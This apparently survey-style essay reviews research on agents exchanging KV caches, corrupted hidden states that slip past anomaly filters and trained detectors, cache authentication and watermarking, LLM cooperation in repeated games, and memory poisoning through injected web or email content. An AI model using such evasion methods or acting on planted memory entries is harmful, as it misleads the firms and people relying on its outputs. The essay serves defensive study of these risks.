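| Receiver after further training, no fuser | 41.5% |
| Receiver paired with a copy of itself | 46.4% |
| Receiver paired with a different model | 48.0% |

Pairing the receiver with a copy of itself therefore produced about 9.5 of the 11 points gained. Those points came from training and extra computation, not from a different model. Fu and colleagues take the last step in the table as evidence that a different model contributes its own understanding. That may be right, but the step added only about 1.5 points.

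When Fu and colleagues replaced the receiver's cache with the translated one instead of combining the two, average accuracy fell to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. They also found cases in which the sender misinterpreted the question and led the receiver to a wrong answer.

Caches are large, so some designs send only part of them. *KVComm* (2025) uses a short calibration to select the layers that seem most relevant, then sends only those layers' keys and values, which reduces the data sent by up to a factor of three.

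### Why a large message may carry little information

The size of a cache is easy to work out. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that appears in many of these experiments, has 36 layers. According to Beheshti and Xu (2026), in *KVMARK*, a paper on protecting caches from tampering, each layer stores eight keys and eight values for every token, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

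2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes.

Liu estimates that identifying the token itself takes at most about 17 bits, just over two bytes. The cache entry is therefore about 69,000 times as large. For a stock report of 1,000 tokens, the supplier could send roughly 2 kilobytes of text or 147 megabytes of cache.

But the larger file contains no more information about the warehouse than the text does. A model computes its cache from the text by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the same model and text can compute the same cache, apart from small rounding differences. If X is the text, θ the model's weights and C the cache, then H(C | X, θ) = 0, which means that knowing X and θ leaves no uncertainty about C. A text of 1,000 tokens can take at most 2¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ forms, so the caches computed from such texts by the same model can't take more forms than that, however many bytes each cache fills.

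Latent thoughts don't change this, because the model makes no random choices while producing them. Zou and colleagues calculate that latent thoughts in Qwen3-4B can be 235.7 times as efficient as text. This figure depends on an assumption about how models represent ideas, and it measures how many different states a latent thought could express, not how much information a particular thought contains about the question.

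A cache can still be useful in two situations. The first is when the receiver doesn't have the text. If the supplier keeps its stock table private, for example, the cache can carry what was in the table. The second is when the receiver has the text but can benefit from work the sender has already done on it. For example, an agent that would get a long sum wrong gains by receiving the answer, even though the answer follows from the question.

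The receiver can also check a cache by recomputing it. A purchasing agent that has the supplier's text, instructions and model can run the same calculation and compare the results. A close match shows that the cache came from that text, though the text may be out of date. The purchasing agent most needs the cache when it doesn't have the text, but then it can't make this check.

### Swapping the caches

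When agents do better with caches than with text, the gain could come from the caches' contents or from a general effect of the extra entries, such as making the receiver more likely to answer in the expected format. To separate these explanations, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, gave some receivers the right cache. For others, they replaced it just before it arrived with a cache from a different question, zeros, or random numbers of similar size and spread. If the contents matter, a cache from the wrong question should lower accuracy.

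The researchers first tested LatentMAS on questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender saw four invented facts, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question asking which of four names went with a given word. The researchers generated the facts at random, so no model could have learned them in training. They also tried a cache made from facts in the same format but unrelated to the question. Each result for Qwen3-8B covers three runs of 500 questions.

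| Cache the receiver got | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right one | 100% |
| One made from irrelevant facts | 23% to 25% |
| One from a different question | 11% to 12% |
| Zeros | about 2% |

The right cache delivered the private facts, since guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. The result was similar with Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4. With Mistral-Nemo-12B, accuracy with the right cache was only 84% to 86%, even though the model answered almost every question correctly when its prompt contained the facts as text. Some of the information was therefore lost or unusable, despite the proof that the transfer is lossless.

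Qwen3-8B also scored 100% when given the facts as text. Cheng and colleagues included this condition to check that the questions were answerable, not to compare text with caches, but a few plain sentences would have worked at least as well as the cache here.

The receiver did worse than guessing with caches from a different question because it relied on them. It gave the answer that would have been correct for the other question in about 64% to 65% of cases, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache held irrelevant facts. A purchasing agent that received the cache for another customer's order might therefore use that customer's stock figure for its own order, with no sign that anything was wrong.

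The results were very different on standard tests, where the receiver already has everything it needs. The table compares four conditions, including one in which the receiver had no cache.

| Model and test | Right cache | Cache from another question | Zeros | No cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school maths | 90.8% | 89.2% | 92.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, science | 88.3% | 88.1% | 95.8% | 95.6% |
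| Qwen3-8B, school maths | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, science | 96.6% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, medicine | 75.2% | 74.8% | 60.5% | 64.2% |

Receiving the right cache instead of a mismatched one made almost no difference. Across these five cases and two more with Qwen3-14B, a statistical test put the difference within 2.8 points in either direction. Cheng and colleagues chose that limit in advance because it is the average gain Zou and colleagues report for LatentMAS over text. Cheng and colleagues detected an advantage for the right cache only with Qwen3-4B on school maths, where it was about 1.5 points. They found no advantage with Mistral-Nemo-12B, but the results varied too much to establish the 2.8-point limit.

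Filling the cache with random numbers reduced accuracy almost to zero in every case with the Qwen3 models, so the receivers were certainly using whatever they received. On the medical questions, having a cache helped a great deal, but one from a different question helped nearly as much as the right one. Part of the benefit was in formatting, since the scoring program could not find a valid answer in 554 of 2,500 responses written without a cache, compared with 34 written with the right one. On the science test, Qwen3-4B scored about seven points higher with no cache than with the right one, so the earlier agents' work made its answers worse.

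Zhang and Emu (2026) ran a separate audit with controlled replacements in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* and also concluded that overall accuracy does not show what a hidden-state message contributes. The two audits mean that a gain on a standard test is poor evidence that one agent has learned something from another, but neither undermines the claim that caches save time.

Cheng and colleagues also gave the invented facts to the other two systems. They tested the fuser that Fu and colleagues had released for sending caches from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B answered 23% of questions correctly with the right cache and 21% to 25% with a mismatched one, so they detected no transfer of the facts. A version of the test in ordinary prose gave the same result. KVComm's method, sending 11 of 36 layers, did somewhat better, with 31% to 33% correct for the right cache and 22% to 23%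 for a mismatched one.

This is limited evidence against Cache-to-Cache, because Fu and colleagues trained the fuser with both models processing the same text, so it never had to carry facts that only the sender knew. Most of the gains they report are also for receivers much smaller than Qwen3-8B. In the pump order, however, the buyer needs facts that only the sender knows. Two firms running different models would have to show that a translated cache carries a stock figure before either could rely on it.

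### A corrupted state behind a plausible statement

Once a receiver acts on a cache, it matters who can alter that cache. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this with several specialist agents, each holding part of the evidence needed to answer a question. Each specialist sent a short visible statement and its full KV cache to a coordinator, which gave the final answer. In the text version, the coordinator received only the statements. All the agents in the main tests ran on Qwen3-4B.

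The caches helped when every agent was honest. On 65 questions, the coordinator's answer matched the expected one exactly in 22 cases with caches (0.338) and 15 with text (0.231). With so few questions, this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14), but caches also did better in larger tests. On 7,405 questions from another collection, the rates were 0.450 with caches and 0.244 with text.

The comparison favours the caches in one respect because they cover the evidence each specialist processed, while the text version reduces it to a short statement. A single model that received all the evidence as text answered 18 of the 65 questions correctly. The caches took up about 279 megabytes per question, equivalent to roughly 1,900 tokens by the calculation above.

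Brito and Baquero then had one specialist in each group misbehave. In one test, it supported a chosen wrong answer. In others, they corrupted the hidden state behind its visible statement, which stayed plausible. The baseline for these tests is 21 correct answers, from a separate run with no attack.

| Condition | Correct answers out of 65 |
|---|---|
| No attack | 21 |
| One specialist argues for a wrong answer | 15 |
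| One specialist's hidden state corrupted | 0 |
| Corrupted state, with a filter on visible statements | 9 to 10 |
| Corrupted state, with a filter for unusual states | 22 to 25 |
| State altered to look normal, with the same filter | 5 |

A single bad state could therefore ruin every answer, even though the other specialists were honest. When the researchers attacked visible statements instead, the text version still got 18 to 21 answers right. The two kinds of attack are not equivalent, but a coordinator can ignore a nonsensical statement and use the others, whereas a corrupted cache disrupts the coordinator's own computation. The damage also depended on how the hidden state was changed, since one large alteration had no measurable effect on accuracy.

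The filter on visible statements failed because it never examined the caches. It also judged the statements poorly. In the test where one specialist argued for a wrong answer, it rejected honest specialists almost as often as dishonest ones (89 of 188 compared with 33 of 65). People who want agents to use only readable messages could cite this result, but it also shows that a readable statement offers little protection when the receiver acts on something else.

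The filter for unusual states caught every crude corruption without rejecting an honest specialist, but it missed all 65 states from an attacker who knew the model's weights and kept the altered state within the normal range. A trained detector also rejected none of the bad states from an attack designed to avoid it, and the system answered 6 questions correctly, compared with 7 when it discarded a specialist at random. Attackers who could not use the model's weights to tailor their changes to each question did much less harm. Keeping the weights private may therefore help, but this isn't possible for openly published models like Qwen3-4B.

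### Authentication codes and watermarks

Cryptography protects better against changes made in transit. Brito and Baquero attached a message authentication code to each cache. The code covered a hash of the cache and of the visible statement, and the identities of the specialist, the model and the session. The check accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones.

A standard code with a secret key should produce these perfect scores, so they mainly show that the software worked. The researchers ran most of the test on stored descriptions of the caches because the earlier runs had not saved the full caches. Separate checks on complete data confirmed that the code detects a change to even one number.

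The system also needs a rule for what to do after a cache fails the check. On the 65 questions, the system answered 22 correctly when it dropped the affected specialist and 12 when it used the specialist's visible statement instead. On 100 questions from the other collection, the two rules did about equally well, with 45 and 46 correct.

As with signed messages, a valid code does not rule out a compromised sender. The supplier's agent could attach a harmless statement to a corrupted cache and produce a valid code for both. The code proves that the same sender produced the cache and the statement, but not that the two agree. To rule out this attack, the buyer would need evidence of what the sender was running.

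Beheshti and Xu try to go further with KVMARK, which hides a watermark in the cache itself. The sending agent slightly raises or lowers some of the numbers in each cached key and value, following a pattern set by a secret key. A checker with the secret key then measures how closely the cache follows the pattern. In the LatentMAS chain, the watermark did not noticeably affect accuracy. Unaltered watermarked caches scored about 0.31, and caches checked with the wrong key scored close to zero. KVMARK accepts any cache that scores above 0.01.

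Beheshti and Xu report 100% detection under every form of tampering they tried, but this means the checker still found the watermark after the tampering, not that it detected the tampering itself.

| What happened to the cache | Watermark score | Accuracy on school maths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Harmless compression | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| Tampering with the values | 0.291 | 0.0% |
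| A subtler attack on keys and values | 0.302 | 1.4% |

Every cache in this table would pass as authentic under the paper's rule. Raising the threshold would not help, because the harmless compression lowered the score more than the attack that reduced accuracy to 1.4%. That attack lowered the average score by 0.005, which is less than the usual variation between untouched caches. Scores for individual layers did fall in the layers the researchers had tampered with, but they measured this against the same caches before the attack, which a real checker would not have. An authentication code would have rejected every altered cache, even the harmlessly compressed one.

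KVMARK is more useful for checking whether an agent has kept the work it received. In LatentMAS, each agent adds to the end of the cache and leaves the earlier part unchanged, so the planner's watermark should still be present when the cache reaches the last agent. When all the agents were honest, the checker found it in all 500 tests. When the critic replaced the planner's work with made-up work, the checker found the planner's watermark in only 3 of 500 tests, even if the critic had added its own valid watermark. An authentication code on the critic's cache alone would not reveal the replacement.

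The watermark can also prevent an attacker from reusing an old cache. With a fixed key, a cache from an earlier question passed the check every time. When Beheshti and Xu derived the key partly from the question, only 1 of 500 old caches passed. For the pump order, this would stop someone from presenting the cache from last month's order as the answer to this month's.

Adding the watermark is slow enough to be a practical obstacle. A cache of 14 tokens took about 0.22 seconds, and the time grows in proportion to length, so 1,000 tokens would take around 16 seconds. Beheshti and Xu expect more efficient code to reduce this time substantially.

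KVMARK's developers acknowledge that it cannot detect an agent that keeps its input, adds a valid watermark and then deliberately produces misleading content. A dishonest supplier's agent could give a false stock figure this way.

### What a cache reveals about its sender

A cache sent honestly can also harm the sender. Before answering the buyer, the supplier's agent may have processed the lowest price the supplier would accept and other customers' orders. If the agent sends its full cache, the buyer receives the model's processed form of this information, although the supplier meant to disclose only that it had 400 pumps.

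Fu and colleagues suggest that caches could improve privacy because agents would no longer exchange text. Caches may hide the information from a person who glances at the messages, but not from someone with a compatible model. In the test with invented facts, Qwen3-8B answered every question about the sender's private information from the cache alone.

*LCGuard* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a function that alters a cache before the agent sends it. The function is meant to keep what the receiver needs for the task while making the sender's private inputs harder to reconstruct. It consistently reduced leakage across several model families and kept accuracy competitive. Reconstruction may still be possible, however, and the paper leaves agents with different model designs to future work.

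The supplier could avoid most of this risk by stating in a signed sentence that it has 400 pumps. The buyer would have to trust the figure either way, but the supplier would know exactly what it had disclosed.

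## Whether a shared record of past conduct builds trust

The buyer still has to decide whether to believe the supplier's message, whatever form it takes. The supplier's conduct on earlier orders is useful evidence. If the two firms expect to trade again and both can look up what happened before, the supplier also has a reason to keep its promises, even where no court would enforce them.

### Why the chance of another order matters

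Researchers usually model trust based on past conduct as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. According to *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces*, people have more incentive to cooperate when they meet repeatedly, but the strategies they can use depend on how much they remember. A player who remembers nothing has to treat honest and dishonest partners alike.

In the pump order, to cooperate is to keep the deal and to defect is to break it. The payoffs are still 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 against 0 if only one defects. Suppose that after each order there is a probability δ of another, and that both firms follow a rule called grim trigger: cooperate until anyone defects, then defect for good. A firm that always cooperates can expect

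3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A firm that defects gets 5 points in that round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, so δ must be at least one half. If δ, the chance of another order, is 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14.

This makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each firm expects the other to defect, defecting is still its best choice, however long they trade.

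### What one slip does to an unforgiving memory

Deliveries also fail by accident. Suppose each firm does the opposite of what it intended once in a hundred rounds. The chance that at least one of them slips in a given round is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199, so the first slip comes after about 50 rounds on average. Under grim trigger, that first accident ends cooperation.

Other rules are less severe. Under tit for tat, a firm cooperates first and then copies the other's last move. Under generous tit for tat, it does the same but randomly ignores some defections. The firms could also agree that after any defection, both will defect for two rounds and then cooperate again.

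| Response to a defection | Lowest δ that deters cheating | After one slip | Average payoff over 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect for good | 0.50 | Cooperation ends | 1.2 |
| Defect for two rounds, then start afresh | 0.62 | Cooperation returns after two rounds | 2.9 |
| Tit for tat | 0.67 | The firms take turns defecting until another slip | 2.3 |
| Generous tit for tat, forgiving one time in four | 0.89 | Cooperation returns after about three retaliations | 3.0 |

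Forgiveness greatly improves the payoff, but a forgiving rule needs a higher chance of another round, δ, to deter cheating. Under the two-round rule, a firm that cheats gains 2 at once and loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so δ + δ² must be at least 1. Under generous tit for tat, a firm that cheats once and then cooperates gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round unless the other firm forgives it. Even if another round is certain, the other firm can forgive at most one defection in three and still deter cheating.

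Some rules forgive too easily. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 points and changes one that earned 0 or 1. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both return to cooperation after a single round of mutual defection. But a player who defects deliberately earns 5 and then 1, the same total as two rounds of cooperation, and comes out ahead if the game ends before the second round.

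Deterrence therefore requires very little memory when the firms are likely to trade again. A shared record of the last few rounds also helps them agree on who defected and when the penalty ends. However, in the model in *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory*, perfect memory leads to systematically higher cooperation, though the players remember payoffs rather than a partner's conduct.

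### The Memory Curse experiments

Language models don't necessarily follow any of these rules. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had two or three copies of the same model play each other for up to 500 rounds. Every copy could see the moves and payoffs of the most recent rounds, from none to 80 of them. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move. The prompt asked it to maximise its long-run total and gave a 99% chance of another round. The researchers tested seven open models on four games:

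- Prisoner's dilemma: the payoffs are 300, 200, 100 and 0, for which the threshold under grim trigger is again one half.
- Public goods: as in the promise experiments, a shared pool grows by half, but here three players each put in one point or nothing.
- Traveler's dilemma: each player claims 2, 3, 4 or 5. Equal claims are paid in full. Otherwise both get the lower claim, with 2 added for the player who made it and 2 taken from the other. Cooperating means claiming 5.
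- Trust game: each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if neither does, but one of them can take 20 by defecting and leave the other with nothing.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with two rounds of history visible, then with 80.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74.0 → 53.0 | 70.3 → 35.3 | 51.2 → 9.5 |
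| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 43.5 → 5.2 | 42.0 → 2.7 | 28.7 → 3.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75.4 → 4.0 | 92.8 → 12.6 | 92.7 → 7.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 99.8 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 50.8 → 6.9 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 82.6 → 45.8 | 99.2 → 100 | 45.0 → 2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.9 → 85.3 | 74.9 → 50.3 | 25.2 → 16.6 | 37.8 → 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99.2 → 97.9 | 88.9 → 8.0 | 98.0 → 98.3 |

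Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as "cursed", meaning that longer history reduced cooperation. The size of the effect varied widely. In the trust game, cooperation fell by 85 points for GPT-OSS-120B but only three for Mistral. GPT-OSS-20B's fall to 20.6% in the prisoner's dilemma was an exception, since five of the seven models almost always cooperated in that game when they had any history.

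In 23 of the 28 combinations, agents cooperated more with 80 rounds of history than with none, though sometimes only slightly.

The models' reasoning gives some idea of what went wrong. With two rounds visible in the trust game, a Gemma agent switched to cooperation to break a run of defections. With 80 rounds visible, it noted that its partner always defected and decided to keep doing the same. Across the games, the models used words about cooperation less often as the history grew (57% less for GPT-OSS-20B), while their use of words about risk and betrayal stayed about the same. These word counts don't establish the cause.

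### Replacing the history

A long history also makes the prompt longer, which might itself confuse a model. To separate the effect of length from that of the history's content, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the older ones with invented rounds in which both players had cooperated.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 real, 40 invented | 2 real, 78 invented | Only 2 real rounds visible |
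|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5% | 10.6% | 84.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4% | 13.5% | 36.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9% | 31.6% | 97.4% | 50.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2% | 11.6% | 87.9% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8% | 28.5% | 45.4% | 37.8% |

The prompt was equally long in the first three columns, so length alone can't explain the collapse. The last column, from the main experiment, shows that all five models cooperated more with 78 invented good rounds than with a short history and no invented rounds. A long record of good conduct can therefore build cooperation even when the record is false, which a supplier with a bad past could exploit.

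In the traveler's dilemma, the researchers also tried invented histories that mixed full cooperation with full defection. With two real rounds, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 41.8% of the time after a history of only full cooperation and 3.1% after a mixed one. Gemma's cooperation rate fell only slightly, from 99.0% to 94.5%.

### Changing how the models reason

Liu and colleagues suspected that models cooperate more when they think about future rounds. They trained Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of reasoning from the public goods game, selected because they considered future rounds. When the model could see 80 past rounds, the training raised its cooperation by 14.7 points in the prisoner's dilemma and 79.3 in the traveler's dilemma, with gains in the other two games falling between these. The training covered only one of the four games, so the model hadn't just memorised the right move in each.

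But 98% of the reasoning that met the standard for looking ahead ended in a cooperative move, so the training may simply have taught Mistral to cooperate. The researchers say their design reduces this possibility but doesn't eliminate it. The results also don't show how the retrained model would treat a partner that keeps defecting. An agent that cooperates with everybody would score 100% on this test, even though a dishonest supplier could cheat it on every order.

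Removing the written reasoning often raised cooperation too. When the prompt asked only for a move, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of rounds of the trust game with 80 rounds visible, up from 6.9%. Qwen's cooperation in the traveler's dilemma rose from 8.0% to 85.2%. These were each model's largest gains in any game. Gemma's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53.0% to zero without reasoning. Even without reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma dropped from 96.8% to 25.3% as the history grew from two rounds to 80.

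The researchers also paired an agent that saw two rounds with one that saw 80. In the trust game, the agent with the shorter memory cooperated 10 to 28 points more often. But that agent was always the first player, and the two roles have different payoffs, so the role may explain some of the gap. Cooperating more than one's partner also lowers one's payoff in this game. A buyer that forgets a supplier's old failures makes the relationship easier to repair, but the buyer bears the loss if the supplier takes advantage.

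The experiments were also limited to open models, all much weaker than the best current systems. Each model played only with copies of itself, so all the players in a game shared the same faults. With three runs per setting, some averages are very uncertain. GPT-OSS-20B's average of 20.6%, for example, had a standard deviation of 15.1 points across runs. The record contained only moves and payoffs, and agents had no way to explain a defection or apologise for it.

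### Evidence from people and other models

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments*, found a similar pattern in people, on a much smaller scale. They had 368 students play a prisoner's dilemma in groups of eight, changing anonymous partners each round. The screen showed each player what the two of them had done in their last zero to four meetings. Players couldn't recognise one another, so this was all they could know about a partner.

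Without any record, cooperation fell to about 10%. With a record of any length, it ended above 50%. It was highest, at about 60%, when the record covered two meetings, significantly higher than with four. Past defections influenced players more than past cooperation did, which may be why a longer mixed record reduced cooperation. But players were less likely to defect the longer an unbroken record of cooperation was. The models in the replaced-history test also responded well to a long run of good conduct.

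Liu and colleagues cite this study as evidence that too long a memory harms human cooperation. But its longest record covered four meetings, so we can't infer from it how people would use a record of 80.

No one seems to have directly replicated the long-history experiment with newer or mixed models. The closest study is *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), which used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model that is no longer recent. It placed 100 agents on a plane, where each could move and play a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours.

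| Past interactions visible per neighbour | Cooperation with assigned personalities | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

In this study, even one remembered interaction did harm, whereas a little history helped a great deal in the other two. The setting may explain the difference. Agents without history could still see whether each neighbour was currently cooperating and could move towards those who were. The software also flipped 3% of choices at random, so a record would include accidental defections by agents that had chosen to cooperate. Agents with low agreeableness or high anxiety also defected more, which gave others reasons for distrust. Hishiki and colleagues withdrew a second set of results, for a small Gemma model, until they can validate it.

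Different models can cooperate when they have a full record of a short game. In *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, by Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), four small open models each played GPT-4.1 mini for 15 rounds with the pump order's payoffs. Both sides cooperated in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. But Leon and colleagues didn't vary the length of the history, and 15 rounds are too few to show the decline clearly.

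### What a record should keep

The evidence supports keeping a record, but a raw list of moves may be a bad way to present it. Suppose both firms follow tit for tat and the supplier delivers late once by mistake. If nothing interrupts the cycle of retaliation, each firm will defect about 40 times in the next 80 rounds. A simple count would make both look like habitual cheats. A better summary would show that one late delivery started the cycle and that every later defection was a response to the one before.

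The record could also include reasons for failures. If a storm closed the road, the buyer loses nothing by forgiving the delay and avoids starting a feud. But the supplier has an incentive to blame the weather for deliberate failures too, so its own explanation is weak evidence. A report from the delivery company would be better evidence, and it need not be perfect. By the earlier calculation for generous tit for tat, the supplier gains nothing by cheating as long as at most one in three deliberate failures passes as an accident and another round is nearly certain.

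Old failures could also expire. This weakens deterrence only a little if the firms trade often, because two rounds of punishment are enough whenever δ is above 0.62. But the buyer would lose some information about the supplier's reliability. Liu and colleagues suggest selective forgetting and strategic summaries as topics for future work, but have not tested them.

A supplier that could edit its own record would remove its failures, and a buyer with sole control could threaten a bad entry to get a discount. The firms could instead keep an append-only log of deliveries and payments, where either can add a signed correction or objection but neither can delete an entry. Their agents would normally read a third party's summary of the log, and could check the log itself when they disagreed with the summary.

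### Reputation across partners

A buyer that needs pumps once every ten years gives the supplier little reason to protect the relationship. If other buyers can read the same record, the relevant δ is the chance that the supplier will trade again with any of them. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that cooperation can be rational even between strangers, provided they can see enough of each other's past and are likely to play again.

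A shared record of past conduct may need to include who the other party was. If a supplier refuses to ship to a buyer that never pays, a list of moves would show a defection, even though refusing to deal with cheats discourages cheating. Including the buyer's own record would put the refusal in context, but a reader might then need the records of the buyer's earlier partners too. Tewolde and colleagues report no consensus on how far back these records should go. In theory the extra detail can help, but people seem to judge others mostly by what they did, regardless of whom they did it to.

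They also tested six language models in mixed groups on four games. All of them defected when a game was played only once. Repeated play encouraged cooperation, but that cooperation "deteriorates drastically when co-players vary". Binding contracts, and mediators that act for players who delegate to them, worked best among the more capable models. A shared record may therefore be more useful in the pump trade alongside a contract than in place of one.

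### Agents that discard their identity

A bad record only matters if the agent has to keep it. An agent known only by its public key can create a new one with almost no effort. If buyers trusted newcomers at once, a supplier could defect, change its key and earn 5 points from a new buyer every round.

Buyers can prevent this by making newcomers earn their trust. Suppose no one cooperates with a new identity for its first two rounds, so it gets 1 point in each instead of 3. A cheat that changes its key then loses as much as it would under the two-round penalty, so it gains nothing by cheating if δ is at least 0.62. Honest newcomers also lose 4 points over those two rounds. A non-refundable fee of 2/δ for each identity would also remove the gain from cheating, and honest newcomers would lose less. Or buyers could require a certificate that ties the key to a registered company, which is much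 harder to replace than a key.

The opposite problem arises when an agent keeps its name but changes in other ways. The supplier could switch to a different model or give the old one new instructions, and hundreds of successful orders would still be recorded under the same key. Those orders are good evidence about the company and its warehouse, but weaker evidence of how the new agent will behave. Recording the model and version behind each order would let buyers give less weight to orders handled by earlier versions, if they could be sure the supplier reported every change.

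## How shared memory spreads false and private information

A delivery log covers one supplier's conduct, but agents often share much more, including notes on suppliers, summaries of finished jobs and instructions for repeating them. An agent that relies on this shared memory also relies on whatever the writers of those entries had read.

### The life of a false entry

Suppose the buyer runs five agents, for purchasing, production planning, the warehouse, finance and maintenance. Each keeps private notes, and all can read a shared memory store. The purchasing agent opens a page on the supplier's website that lists 400 pumps in stock. The page is a month old, and the supplier now has 40.

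The purchasing agent writes "supplier has 400 pumps" in its private notes and leaves out the date. At the end of the day, the memory software promotes useful notes to the shared store, so the claim now looks like something the whole firm knows. When the planning agent asks about pumps, the software adds the entry to the agent's prompt, so the planning agent books a shutdown for Friday. It then writes a new entry: "Shutdown confirmed, 400 pumps available." The finance agent later finds two entries that agree and pays in advance.

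Nobody lied, but every step after the first could have been the same if an attacker had planted the figure. Correcting the original note would not change the planning agent's entry.

### Faults without an attacker

An O'Reilly article argues that memory, more than messaging, determines whether a group of agents works as a team. It cites a study by Cemri and colleagues of over 1,600 records of agents at work, in which misalignment between agents accounted for 36.9% of failures. The figure is weak evidence about memory in particular, because agents can become misaligned for other reasons and the article promotes a database, MongoDB. However, the faults it describes are well known from ordinary databases.

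Shared memory can spread false information through stale reads, in which an agent uses a value that has since changed. Memory software often searches by similarity of meaning, so a question about pumps matches "400 pumps in stock" from Monday just as well as "40 pumps in stock" from Wednesday. Unless the search also takes the date into account, it may return the older entry.

Agents can also overwrite each other's updates. Suppose the store lists 400 pumps in the buyer's own warehouse, and two agents read that figure at the same time. The maintenance agent takes 100 pumps and writes 300. The planning agent takes 50 and writes 350. The store now shows 350 pumps when only 250 remain, with no sign of the missing update. To prevent this, the software can attach a version number to each entry and reject a write if the version has changed since the agent read it. The planning agent would then have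 to read the new figure, 300, and write 250. Retrying rejected writes takes some time.

Context can also go missing. A summary may shorten "400 pumps, of which 360 are reserved" to "400 pumps". If the store doesn't show that the purchasing agent has already placed the order, another agent may order 400 more. Version numbers don't help with a missing qualification or a figure that was wrong from the start.

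### How often poisoned entries survive

An attacker can poison an agent's memory without access to the memory store. Putting false content in an email or web page that the agent reads may be enough. Prompt injection, in which outside content contains instructions for the agent, normally works only while that content is in the prompt, but a poisoned memory entry can influence the agent each time the software retrieves it.

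*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways content enters an agent's long-term memory. An agent may save something because a text tells it to, or because its standing instructions tell it to keep useful information. Software may condense a long conversation into a few notes. An agent may also turn a finished job into a procedure for later use.

Dash and colleagues' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 cases. In each one, an agent does an ordinary task, such as handling email or files, that involves harmful outside content. A language model then judges whether the agent's memory contains the harmful content, and a later session tests whether that content affects what the agent does. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The last column of the table shows the product of the two rates for each type of attack, averaged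 across types.

| Agent | Harmful content stored | Later behaviour affected, if stored | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | about 5% |
| Hermes | 67% | 65% | about 43% |

Hermes saves information more readily and adds its saved memory to every new session, while OpenClaw consults its memory only when it calls a search tool. The difference in saving was largest for false statements that looked like ordinary facts, which Hermes stored 64.5% of the time and OpenClaw 8.3%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the design choices that help an agent on long jobs also make it easier to poison.

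The best of the four prompt-injection filters the study tested caught 84% of attacks with obvious warning signs but only 42.5% of those without, because a plausible false fact looks like a true one. The study used a single model and excluded memory stores shared by several users, so its results cover how false content enters one agent's memory but not how it spreads to others.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compares five memory systems on 155 sequences of tasks. The agent starts each task with a fresh prompt and whatever its memory system retrieves. False content usually appears once, in the first task, so it can influence later tasks only through memory. The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent's model, on the 93 sequences that each stay within one area, such as banking or travel. For the last column, another model rewrote the harmful content to suit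 each memory system.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Affected after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% | 30% |

All five systems were susceptible, and four of them almost always stored at least part of the harmful content. The systems differed more in what happened afterwards. Graphiti kept the text but searched facts extracted from it. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, those facts left out the harmful part.

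The content also spread to new entries. Before rewriting, 18% to 40% of retrievals containing it included an entry that agents had written or changed after the original attack. After rewriting, the range was 37% to 63%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same message can make that message look like an established rule.

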